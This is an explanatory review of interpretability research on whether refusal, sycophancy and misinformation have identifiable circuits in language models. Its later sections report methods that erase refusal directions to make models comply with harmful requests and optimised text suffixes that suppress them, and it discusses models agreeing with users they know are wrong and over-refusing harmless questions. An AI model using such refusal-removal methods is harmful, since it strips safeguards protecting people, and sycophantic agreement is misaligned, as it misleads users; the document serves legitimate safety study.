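# Do harmful compliance, sycophancy and misinformation have identifiable circuits in language models?

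## What the question asks

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by the computations inside it. Its best-known results on language models concern narrow skills, such as continuing a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. Researchers have traced some of these skills to circuits, which are small sets of internal parts and the connections between them. They disagree on whether language models also have circuits for three broader behaviours that matter for safety: complying with harmful requests, agreeing with users who are wrong (sycophancy), and stating falsehoods (misinformation).

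Two cases show what such a circuit would have to explain. In the first, a user asks a chat model how to make a nerve agent at home, and the model may refuse or start listing ingredients. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) found in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, refused only 62.7% of the harmful prompts they gave it.

In the second case, a user writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney and asks for confirmation. A model that answers "Canberra" when asked plainly may still say yes. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) sets out two accounts of why. Under "blind agreement", training has taught the model to please the user, and nothing inside it distinguishes the user's correct beliefs from incorrect ones. Under "registered-but-overridden", the parts of the model that respond to any false statement also respond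 to this one, but later parts still produce agreement. The user sees the same answer either way, but under the second account the model already contains an error signal that developers could use, while under the first that signal would have to come from better training.

### Components, edges and circuits

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score. To compute the scores, it keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back, so the stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

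Most layers come in pairs, an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, each moving information from the stream at one token's position to the stream at another's. An MLP layer transforms each position separately through its neurons, and it typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Heads, neurons and whole MLP layers are the model's components, the parts an experimenter can intervene on one at a time.

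The input to a late component is a sum with one term for each earlier component, because components add their outputs. An experimenter can change one term and leave the rest alone. Each term is called an edge, meaning a connection that carries one component's output to another. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) treats the whole model as a graph of components and edges, and defines a circuit as an end-to-end subgraph responsible for a specific behaviour. A circuit includes its edges, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also notes, so a list of important heads leaves out part of the circuit. These graphs are large. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) counted 260,956 candidate edges leading up to layer 15 alone in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a mid-sized model from Alibaba.

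The usual example of a known circuit is the induction head. When a text contains the sequence A B and later A again, the induction head makes the model more likely to predict B. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". The circuit consists of two attention heads in different layers. The first copies some information about each token into the next position, so the position that holds B also carries information about A. When A appears again, the second head attends to that position and raises the probability of B. The circuit needs two layers because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, B and the second A initially have no information in common. Because the rule works for any A and B, a researcher can write it down as a small algorithm.

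Even here, less is known about broader behaviours. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) asked whether induction heads also account for in-context learning, a model's tendency to predict better the more text it has already read. They measured it as the difference in prediction error between the 500th and the 50th token, and they studied 34 models using more than 50,000 ablations (an ablation removes a component's contribution to see what changes). They rated their evidence that induction heads supply most of this ability as strong and causal for small models with only attention layers, but as medium and correlational for large models. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with a competing candidate, function-vector heads. Refusal and sycophancy are arguably more like in-context learning in general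 than like copying a repeated phrase.

### How experiments measure the three behaviours

A circuit explains a change in some number, so an experimenter must first decide which number stands for the behaviour.

Researchers usually measure harmful compliance through its opposite, refusal. They can let the model write its answers and have a second model label each one as a refusal or not, which gives a refusal rate. Another method takes less compute because it requires no generated text. The experimenter takes the probability p, at the end of the prompt, that the model will open with a refusal, and converts it to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Zero means an even chance. The unmodified model that Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu studied averaged 4.943 on harmful prompts, or odds of about 140 to 1 in favour of refusing.

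Habibi and colleagues measured refusal by the log-probability of the words "I can't", which they estimate covers about 88% of refusals and misses the subtler ones. Their Llama model gave "I can't" an average probability of 63.1% on harmful prompts, but a judge model counted 74.0% of the Llama model's answers to a sample of 100 such prompts as refusals. They also caution against equating refusal with safety, because a model that refuses a request may comply with a rephrased version, and an answer that technically complies may include appropriate caveats.

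Studies measure sycophancy in more ways, and the measures differ more from one another. Pandey takes trivia questions and tells the model "I believe the answer to 'q' is", followed by a right or a wrong answer and the question "Am I correct?" The score is how often the model agrees with the wrong answers. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) lists other set-ups from earlier work: a bare "are you sure?" after the model has answered, a user's opinion stated alongside the question, biased feedback on a user's work, and the repetition of a user's mistake. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu instead have OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini rate each answer from 0 to 100 for "excessive agreement, praise, and validation", so an answer can score high without containing anything false. They also induce the behaviour differently, by instructing the model to be sycophantic and comparing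 the result with that of the opposite instruction.

Beyond these technical differences, the term "sycophancy" covers conceptually different behaviours. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) adopts a typology with three types: agreement with a disprovable claim, uncritical agreement with a judgement or line of reasoning, and alignment with the user's emotional state. The Sydney case belongs only to the first type, and it is unclear why a circuit for it should also be involved in comforting an upset user.

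Misinformation has the least settled definition of the three. Researchers may count wrong answers to factual questions, or wrong verdicts when the model has to label a statement true or false. They may tell the model to lie, as in Pandey's prompt that begins "You are a dishonest assistant". Or they may count how often the model repeats a user's false claim, which is also a measure of sycophancy. The same wrong answer can have different causes. A model may get Australia's capital wrong because it never learned it, while a model told to lie may well have the right answer available.

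One of Pandey's results shows how much these measures can differ. Silencing a small set of heads in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, raised agreement with mistaken users from 28% to 81%, while accuracy in judging facts went from 69% to 70%. A researcher who measured misinformation by true-or-false verdicts would have concluded that these heads hardly matter, while one who counted repetitions of the user's false claims would have concluded that they matter a great deal. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* objects that the heads likely reflect truthfulness rather than the fact that the user holds an opinion, because Pandey found them by contrasting correct with incorrect opinions. If so, the choice of contrast partly determined what kind of circuit the search could find.

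### Faithfulness and necessity

Once the experimenter has a score for the behaviour, they need two runs of the model with different scores, a clean run that shows the behaviour and a corrupted run that does not. The corrupted run may use a different prompt, such as a harmless request instead of a harmful one, or the same prompt with something removed from the activations. The experimenter then copies activations from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measures how the score changes.

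Patching every edge by itself would take far too many runs. Researchers therefore often estimate the effect of each edge from the change in its activation and the slope of the score, averaged along a path between the corrupted and the clean run, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes. The estimates yield a ranking, and the top of the ranking becomes the candidate circuit. Two further runs test it. In the circuit-only run, the candidate keeps its clean activations and everything else gets corrupted ones. In the circuit-ablated run it is the other way round. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu report the outcome as two ratios, faithfulness (F) and necessity (N):

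F = (circuit-only − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

N = (clean − circuit-ablated) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts in the clean run and 10 in the corrupted run, leaving a difference of 80 refusals to explain.

| Invented circuit | Refusals, circuit-only | Refusals, circuit-ablated | F | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 18 | 72/80 = 90% | 72/80 = 90% |
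| B | 18 | 10 | 8/80 = 10% | 80/80 = 100% |
| C | 82 | 82 | 72/80 = 90% | 8/80 = 10% |

Circuit A is the result researchers hope for. Removing circuit B eliminates the refusals, but restoring B alone brings back only a tenth of them, so B must be one step in a longer pathway. Circuit C can produce refusals alone, but the model refuses almost as often without it, which suggests that the model has a backup. If the contributions of the parts simply added up, a circuit that contributes c refusals would raise the corrupted score by c and lower the clean score by c, so F and N would both equal c/80. A gap between F and N therefore means that the circuit interacts with the rest of the model.

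Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu found an example of Case B for sycophancy, a graph of 9,776 edges with N = 101.1% (values above 100% mean overshoot) and F = 16.9%. On the judge's scale, the model scored 81.95 when intact, 20.35 with the graph ablated, and 27.38 with only the graph left. A paper that reported only the ablation could have presented these edges as the sycophancy circuit.

Something like case C occurs in large models, though the word "sufficient" can mislead there. Pandey describes a set of heads in Llama-3.1-70B as causally sufficient without being uniquely necessary. Copying clean activations into them restored 13.1%, against 0.7% for random heads, and the effect of ablating them was indistinguishable from that of ablating random heads. This is good evidence that the heads contribute, but 13.1% is far below the 85% at which Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, following earlier work,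 call a circuit faithful.

The 85% threshold is a convention. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), which applies the same formula for F to narrow tasks, reports circuit size at several thresholds without choosing one. The score has to be reported with the circuit's size, because the complete model trivially reaches 100% on both F and N. The sycophancy graph reaches F = 76.8% at 99,979 edges, a size few people would call small. Both ratios also depend on the corruption, because they measure how much of one particular difference between two runs a circuit carries. The search returns one high-scoring graph, but there may be others.

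### Four possible answers

The behaviour may have a compact circuit. If so, a small share of the model's edges would score high on both F and N on the ordinary prompts that produce the behaviour, and researchers could explain what each part contributes, as with the induction head.

The behaviour may instead depend on a direction that a broad computation writes. A direction is a vector in the space of activations, and how far the residual stream extends along it is used to measure a trait, such as readiness to refuse. Hundreds of components might each add a little to that quantity. Experimenters could then change the behaviour by adding or subtracting the vector, which they call steering, and still find no small set of components that produces it. Successful steering therefore doesn't show whether the behaviour comes from a compact circuit or a broad computation. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu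 stress that a direction which changes behaviour when steered is not necessarily one the model uses without steering.

Heads and neurons may also be the wrong units to look for. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks do not naturally decompose into their architectural components, since single neurons and single heads respond to several unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves (2024) explain one leading hypothesis about the cause, superposition, in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*. An n-dimensional space has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n, so a network can store many more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap. In the residual stream, even the axes are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating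 the stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change what the model does. On this view, a behaviour may correspond to a pattern across many units whose activity rises and falls together, none of which could be singled out as the mechanism. Different searches would then return different sets of units with similar scores, and no single direction would capture the whole pattern.

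A single label may cover several mechanisms. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports that one mode of sycophancy depends on fairly identifiable attention heads, while two others depend on more distributed mechanisms, even though each has its own recognisable representation in the residual stream. An experiment that pooled all three would produce an intermediate score that doesn't accurately describe any of them.

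More than one of these answers can be true of the same model. For example, refusal might have a compact circuit while sycophancy has several mechanisms, some compact and some spread out.

### "Not known" and "does not exist"

In June 2026, Habibi and colleagues wrote that the circuit underlying higher-level behaviours "such as harmful compliance, sycophancy, or misinformation" is "not known a priori", citing Chen, Luo and Pan (2026). They wanted to trace refusal back to training examples. Since they had no circuit to trace, they fitted a simple statistical model of refusal and traced that instead.

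"Not known a priori" means that nobody can specify the circuit before the analysis begins. The claim describes what researchers have found so far, so it can go out of date, perhaps for one model and one definition of the behaviour before the rest. It was arguably open to challenge when it appeared, since Pandey had claimed a shared circuit for sycophancy and lying across twelve models two months earlier. However, Pandey uses "circuit" to mean a small set of heads that serves a similar function across tasks, and traces the connections between heads in only some of the models.

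A failed search is weak evidence for the much stronger claim that no circuit exists, because it covers only one method, one kind of unit, one corruption and graphs up to some size. A better negative result would show how F changes as the graph grows. If F passes 85% only when the graph includes a large part of the model, then no compact circuit made of those units exists for that contrast, though one made of other units still might.

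The difference matters because "attribution" can mean two things. Component attribution scores how much each internal part of the model contributes to an output, such as which heads make it more likely to answer "Yes, Sydney is the capital". Training data attribution scores how much each training example contributed to a behaviour of the trained model. For sycophancy, it might identify conversations in which an assistant gave in to a mistaken user. A researcher can combine the two by asking which training examples shaped a particular component. This question is well posed for induction heads because their location is known. For sycophancy, the researcher must first find the relevant heads or edges, or choose a target that doesn't require them, such as a direction or a fitted model of the behaviour.

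## Reasons to expect circuits for such behaviours, and reasons to doubt them

The main reason to expect circuits for refusal, sycophancy and misinformation is that researchers have found small ones for narrower tasks. The most studied one performs indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "When Anna and Tom got home, Tom gave the keys to", the model should predict "Anna". GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the other in 99.3% of cases, and Wang, Variengien and colleagues explained how in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Some heads detect that one name has occurred twice, others turn later attention away from that name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. The circuit uses 26 of the 144 heads, each at particular token positions, or 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

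This explanation leaves out the MLP layers, although the model can't do the task when all of them after the first are knocked out. The circuit also failed Wang and colleagues' hardest tests.

If models used a separate circuit for every sentence pattern, finding circuits would help little with broad behaviours, so it matters whether models reuse components. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared IOI with a task in which GPT-2 Medium reads a list of three coloured objects and must name the colour of one. The two circuits shared 25 of their 32 top heads. Adjusting four middle-layer heads to behave as they do in IOI raised the model's accuracy on the colour task from 49.6% to 93.7%. But they also note that, in GPT-2 small, a circuit for comparing numbers shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit. *Causal Localization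 of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) concludes that researchers should not assume either way whether components will be reused in a new setting.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* partly answers the worry that neurons are the wrong units. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on subject-verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are" to fit the subject). Measuring neuron activations, instead of the MLP layer's output to the residual stream as earlier work had done, made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The method also works without matched pairs of prompts, which should help with refusal, since it is hard to write a matching harmless prompt for every harmful request. However, the circuit needed about 100,000 edges to pass 80% faithfulness, and according to the paper, a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons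 for a person to interpret easily.

### From one token to a whole answer

These tasks are easier to study than refusal and sycophancy in some respects. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses IOI partly because the right answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score, and because the prompts vary in controlled ways. For example, an experimenter can swap the names without changing the rest of the sentence. A harmful request and a harmless one usually differ in topic, vocabulary and length as well as in harmfulness, so a search that contrasts them may find a circuit that detects a topic, such as chemistry, rather than harmfulness.

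Long answers add another problem, because the model runs once for every token it writes and each run also reads the tokens before it. A circuit found at the first token might explain why the model opens with "I can't" instead of "Sure". If the rest of the answer follows from its opening, that small circuit explains most of the behaviour. But a model can also open with "Sure" and then lecture the user on safety, or begin to refuse and end up helping. For misinformation, there may be no obvious place to look, since the false claim can come in the fourth paragraph of an otherwise accurate answer. The successes on narrow tasks make circuits for these behaviours plausible, but they don't show how large such circuits would be.

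### Several circuits can pass the same tests

Even if a search finds a graph that scores well, that graph may be one of many. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could try every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that reproduced XOR perfectly. They then counted the consistent ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found 535.8 per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in all.

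One experiment started from two candidate algorithms for computing XOR and searched for groups of neurons that responded to interventions just as the algorithm's variables would. It found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm, so starting from the algorithm did not identify a single explanation.

When the hidden layers were widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer interpretations, which is mildly encouraging for language models, but the decline was no longer significant beyond four gates.

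These counts probably exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. Any subgraph that gets every answer right counts as a circuit, so adding one idle neuron to a perfect circuit would produce a second one. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not carry over to large language models, but they think anyone who expects it to disappear should show why. The result casts doubt on whether circuits are unique, not on whether they exist, since the XOR network had 85 of them. It means we can't infer that a model uses a particular graph to refuse just because that graph is sufficient for refusal.

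Different circuits may also implement the same mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five models of the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to copy a token from earlier in the text, but the tokens ranged from rare to common. The circuits had different edges, even when the search was repeated at the same token frequency. Yet the edges specific to one frequency also worked at the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They conclude that each search finds one of a set of interchangeable circuits. The same tests did detect a difference in small models that used two different rules. If two teams publish different sycophancy circuits, they should therefore try each circuit on the other team's prompts before concluding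 that they disagree.

Redundancy is one reason why several circuits can pass. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads that copy the right name only when the usual heads are knocked out. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite similar compensation elsewhere under the name "Hydra effect". If either of two heads can produce a refusal alone, ablating just one changes nothing, so a search that ablates one head at a time discards both. Similar redundancy appears among refusal features, and it might explain why ablating Pandey's heads in a 70-billion-parameter model had no more effect than ablating random ones. Redundancy makes a circuit harder to find, because the experimenter has to test parts jointly and the number of combinations grows quickly. It is a reason to doubt that a compact circuit exists only if the backups are so numerous that a circuit containing them all would include much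 of the model.

### Scores depend on the ablation

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. They measured this by replacing each head outside the circuit with its average activation over sentences containing three unrelated names. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied the procedure. They replaced edges instead of whole heads, used activations from a single other sentence instead of an average, or ablated at every token position. The same circuit scored above 100% under some of these reasonable variants and below 0% under others.

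A circuit's average recovery also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. In an invented example, the full model prefers the right name by 4.0 on one prompt and the circuit alone by 3.6, a recovery of 90%. On a second prompt the values are 0.1 and 0.3, a recovery of 300%. Averaging the preferences before dividing gives 3.9/4.1, or 95%, while averaging the two percentages gives 195%. Miller and colleagues found recoveries of tens of thousands of percent on individual prompts and took the spread as a sign that the circuit fails on many of them. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, consider most of the extreme values harmless because they come from dividing by a number close to zero, on prompts where the full model has almost no preference.

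A more basic difficulty is that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so the correct circuit was not in doubt. The program computes the share of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the position of each token. Setting that edge to zero destroys information the program needs, but replacing it with its value from another prompt changes nothing, because positions are the same in every prompt. The edge therefore correctly counts as part of the circuit under the first ablation but not the second.

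The same would happen with sycophancy. If every prompt in the reference set contains a user's opinion, replacing activations with their average over that set preserves the information that an opinion is present. The resulting circuit would leave out the heads that detect opinions, while a researcher who set activations to zero might have to include them. The term "sycophancy circuit" therefore has no definite meaning until the researcher says what the ablation removes, though this is not evidence that no such circuit exists.

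A circuit's test score also depends on whether the test restores whole components or only the chosen edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. If a list of heads passes a test on whole heads, part of its score may therefore come from connections nobody has identified.

### Circuits change with the wording

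Wu and colleagues separate the instability that comes from drawing new prompts of the same form from the instability that comes from rephrasing them. They can reduce the former by scoring edges better. The usual estimate, known as EAP-IG, relies on the average slope of the score between the corrupted and the clean prompt. Their method, CEAP, instead weights each slope by how far the activation moved in that step. With K steps, a for the activation and g for the slope:

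EAP-IG = (a_K − a_0)/K × (g_0 + … + g_{K−1})

CEAP = g_0(a_1 − a_0) + … + g_{K−1}(a_K − a_{K−1})

Suppose an activation doesn't change for nine of ten steps, while the slope is 1, and then rises by 1 in the last step, where the slope is 0. The rise never affects the output, so CEAP gives the activation a score of 0, but EAP-IG gives it 0.9. On new samples of the same prompts, the circuits CEAP found overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more.

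The more serious problem is that rephrasing a prompt can change the circuit. Wu and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement with several sentence templates and computed a circuit for each prompt. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. In one case, a circuit that should have promoted plural verbs promoted singular ones when applied to a different prompt. Models trained to have very few non-zero weights still used different circuits for different templates. Wu and colleagues argue that a comprehensive circuit may be unattainable because people can phrase a task in countless ways.

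That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The Pythia experiments showed that low overlap in edges does not establish that the computations differ, although they varied word frequency, not sentence form. The reversed verb is better evidence of a real difference, but it is a single case. Even if the conclusion is right, every template Wu and colleagues tested had a circuit. We don't know how the total number of edges grows as more wordings are included. If each new wording used a separate 1% of the edges, ten wordings would use 10% of the model's edges, and the combined circuit would soon stop being compact. If new wordings mostly reused old edges, the total would level off. The rate of growth matters more for sycophancy than for grammar, because a user can put pressure on a model in far more ways than a sentence can combine a subject with a verb.

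Wu and colleagues also question the notion of a task. People decide which prompts belong together, and a network's components need not divide along the same lines. They suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. Under this definition, "sycophancy" might turn out to be several tasks. A task could also be broader than expected, as with the colour questions and the sentences about Anna and Tom, which look unrelated but use mostly the same heads. A refusal circuit might likewise produce "I can't check today's weather". Of the methodological objections, this one comes closest to ruling out a circuit, but it applies only to the label as a whole, and narrower behaviours under that label could still have their own circuits.

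### The complex-systems objection

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think the whole search is a mistake. They describe AI models as complex systems in which huge numbers of components interact through many weak, nonlinear connections. In their view, researchers should not expect to explain a model by tracking individual neurons, just as meteorologists do not predict the weather by tracking individual molecules. They recommend starting from patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach known as representation engineering.

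If this description fits refusal, refusal has no compact circuit. But the essay supports the description mostly with analogies, and a 26-head circuit for IOI shows that it does not fit everything a language model does.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that anyone could compress a leading model's terabytes of weights into a paragraph a person can grasp. That is a good argument against explaining the whole model, but a circuit only has to explain one behaviour. Their related point about edge cases seems stronger. Compression keeps the general pattern and loses the exceptions, and safety failures are often exceptions. A circuit could explain nearly all ordinary refusals without explaining why an unusual prompt gets the model to comply.

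Their remaining argument rests on the field's record. They cite a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The study took months, and the group of components it found performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. They also cite DeepMind's finding that sparse autoencoders (tools that rewrite activations as a few active items from a large learned dictionary) did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. This is evidence that finding circuits takes a lot of work and that the results have not yet justified it, though methods that required less work would weaken the argument.

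Interpretability researchers argued over much of this before the essay, in the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* One participant holds that explaining an important part of a mechanism can be useful even if the rest is unexplained, and that discoveries such as induction heads rule out the view that models' internals are incomprehensible. A sceptic answers that "they do induction" explains perhaps 10–20% of what those heads contribute. For the best example, a single head in GPT-2 small, the explanation recovered 77% of the head's effect, or 30–40% in a stricter version.

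The sceptic and the defender disagree mainly about how much of a model's performance an explanation must cover. The sceptic thinks the figure for large models is around 99%, because by his rough numbers, losing 2% of GPT-4's performance yields GPT-3.5. An explanation covering 90% might then describe only abilities that weaker and safer models already had. The defender thinks 99% is unrealistic, since models are probably a large stack of interacting heuristics, but doubts that it is necessary. For a single behaviour, the defender's position seems more plausible if the aim is to change average behaviour, and the sceptic's if the aim is to guarantee that a rare failure never happens.

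Some researchers would rather judge interpretability research by its uses than by how much of a model it reverse-engineers. The sceptic in the dialogue wants projects that do something useful with a model's internals and compare the result with other methods, and the defender proposes studying why models refuse or hallucinate in order to change it. Méloux and colleagues describe a similar pragmatic position, on which an explanation need not be unique so long as it predicts or controls behaviour. This answers the non-identifiability argument, but they note that an intervention can activate pathways that are normally dormant, so a successful intervention may misrepresent how the model normally works. A developer who only wants fewer sycophantic answers may accept that, but an auditor who wants to know why the model gave a particular answer cannot.

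### Controls for a convincing study

A claim to have found a circuit for one of these behaviours needs a comparison with random sets of the same number of components from the same layers, because ablating almost anything may do some damage. For example, Merullo and colleagues blocked three heads that they believed carried information about which object the question concerned, and accuracy fell to 35%, close to chance among three colours. When they blocked three random heads from the same layers, accuracy was 49.9%, about the same as before any heads were blocked.

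The circuit must also work on prompts that were not used to find it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* selected neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others, but all the pairs followed the same templates. Given the results on rephrasing, a study of sycophancy should hold out entire types of pressure. For example, it could search for the circuit on prompts that state a wrong belief and test it on prompts that only ask "are you sure?"

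Next, the model should write complete answers, since a shift in the first token may disappear a sentence later. Whoever labels these answers should distinguish real compliance from incoherent text, because a damaged model that produces gibberish has also stopped refusing.

Harmless prompts can be used to test whether the circuit is specific to the behaviour. Ablating a refusal circuit should not worsen answers to ordinary questions, and activating it on those questions should produce refusals if it controls refusing. The equivalent test for sycophancy uses prompts in which the user is right. If ablating the circuit also makes the model contradict people who say that the capital of Australia is Canberra, the circuit produces agreement in general.

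## Experiments that add or remove a direction

Researchers can study refusal and sycophancy by finding a vector in the residual stream that separates runs with the behaviour from runs without it, then adding or removing that vector and seeing what the model writes. This takes much less work than tracing the edges of a circuit. It also suits long answers, because the intervention can stay in place for every token the model writes.

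### Extracting and testing a direction

The usual method is a subtraction. The experimenter runs the model on texts that show the behaviour and on texts that don't, records the activation x at the same layer each time, and subtracts one average from the other:

r = mean(x with the behaviour) − mean(x without it)

If r̂ is the same vector rescaled to length 1, the projection x · r̂ measures how far an activation extends along the direction. Steering and ablation change the activation as follows:

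steering: x′ = x + αr

ablation: x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

Suppose a residual stream had only two dimensions, and its average was (5, 2) over sycophantic answers and (1, 2) over honest ones. Then r = (4, 0) and r̂ = (1, 0). A new activation of (3, 4) has a projection of 3 onto r̂, halfway between the two averages. Steering with α = 1 moves it to (7, 4), and ablation moves it to (0, 4). Ablation therefore reduces the projection to 0, below the honest average of 1, which may put the model in a state it would rarely reach without intervention.

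Like a circuit search, the subtraction picks up every difference between the two sets of texts, including length. Adding any large vector can disturb the model, so *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compares its steering vectors for sycophancy with ten random vectors added at the same strength.

### One direction for refusal

The best-known result of this kind comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. At each layer and token position, they subtracted the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones to get a candidate vector. For each model, they kept the candidate that changed refusal most reliably on separate prompts while changing little else.

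The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and erasing the direction made refusals much rarer. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests too. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

The number of models makes this strong evidence that one vector can control refusal. But the search kept only the best candidate, so it doesn't rule out other vectors that would also work. Arditi and colleagues also erased the direction at every layer and token position, which blocks all the components that write to it, however many there are.

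The effect of removing the direction also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction placed at the start of the conversation. Without the direction, Llama-2 70B complied with 62.9% of 159 harmful requests when it had no system prompt, but with only 4.4% when it had its default one, which includes safety guidelines. For Qwen 72B, the system prompt made almost no difference (79.2% without it and 78.0% with it). Arditi and colleagues suspect that model families respond differently to system prompts in general. Llama-2 could still refuse without the direction when it had the system prompt, so the direction was necessary for refusal only with some prompts.

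### Many directions that work

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) used optimisation instead of subtraction to look for further directions. Adding more of a vector had to make refusal steadily more likely. Removing it had to stop the model from refusing harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

Wollschläger and colleagues found regions of such vectors, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every combination λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ in which no λ is negative and the vectors b₁ to bₙ are at right angles to each other. Every tested model from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families had cones of up to five dimensions. The researchers tested 256 vectors sampled from each cone. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the samples had little effect, especially in smaller models, so the figure of five depends on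 how many weak vectors one accepts.

Several directions at right angles do not necessarily mean several mechanisms. Erasing one of two such directions leaves the activations' projection on the other unchanged at that layer. But later layers compute their outputs from the altered activations, and Wollschläger and colleagues found that erasing one direction weakened the other in those layers. They therefore proposed a stricter test based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Two directions count as independent if erasing either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer.

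Several refusal directions passed this test. Each new one had less effect than the last, but all had more effect than random vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together increased compliance, and removing four increased it more than removing the direction from the original subtraction. Removing several subtraction directions from different layers did not produce a similar increase. Wollschläger and colleagues take this as evidence that refusal has distinct mechanisms.

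However, optimisation might find vectors that change the model's behaviour when an experimenter intervenes but that the model never otherwise uses. To check this, Wollschläger and colleagues constructed text suffixes that suppressed one of the independent directions, and these got harmful answers 36% of the time. This shows that text input alone can suppress the direction, but not that suppressing it caused the harmful answers, because the suffixes were also optimised to get a compliant answer by any means.

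Removing the subtraction direction also lowered Qwen 2.5 14B's score on TruthfulQA, a misinformation test built around common misconceptions, from 70.8 to 63.3. Removing the optimised direction lowered it only to 67.9. Much of the apparent link between refusing and answering truthfully therefore came from how the subtraction direction was extracted, though some of the link remained with the optimised direction.

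### Harmfulness and refusal

The direction from Arditi's contrast might represent harmfulness, refusal or a mixture, because the harmful requests are also the ones the models refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by looking at harmful requests that models accepted and harmless ones they refused. The models were chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

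One study compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last token of the whole input, after the markers that close the user's turn. At the end of the instruction, activations for harmful requests that the model accepted resembled those for other harmful requests. At the end of the input, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model accepted. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. The models thus seem to encode harmfulness first and the decision to refuse a few tokens later.

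Subtraction at each position gave a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, whose cosine similarity was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction to harmless requests could make the models refuse them. In Llama 3, refusal rates at the best layers were 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, but the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models. Someone who measured only refusals might have mistaken the two directions for versions of the same one.

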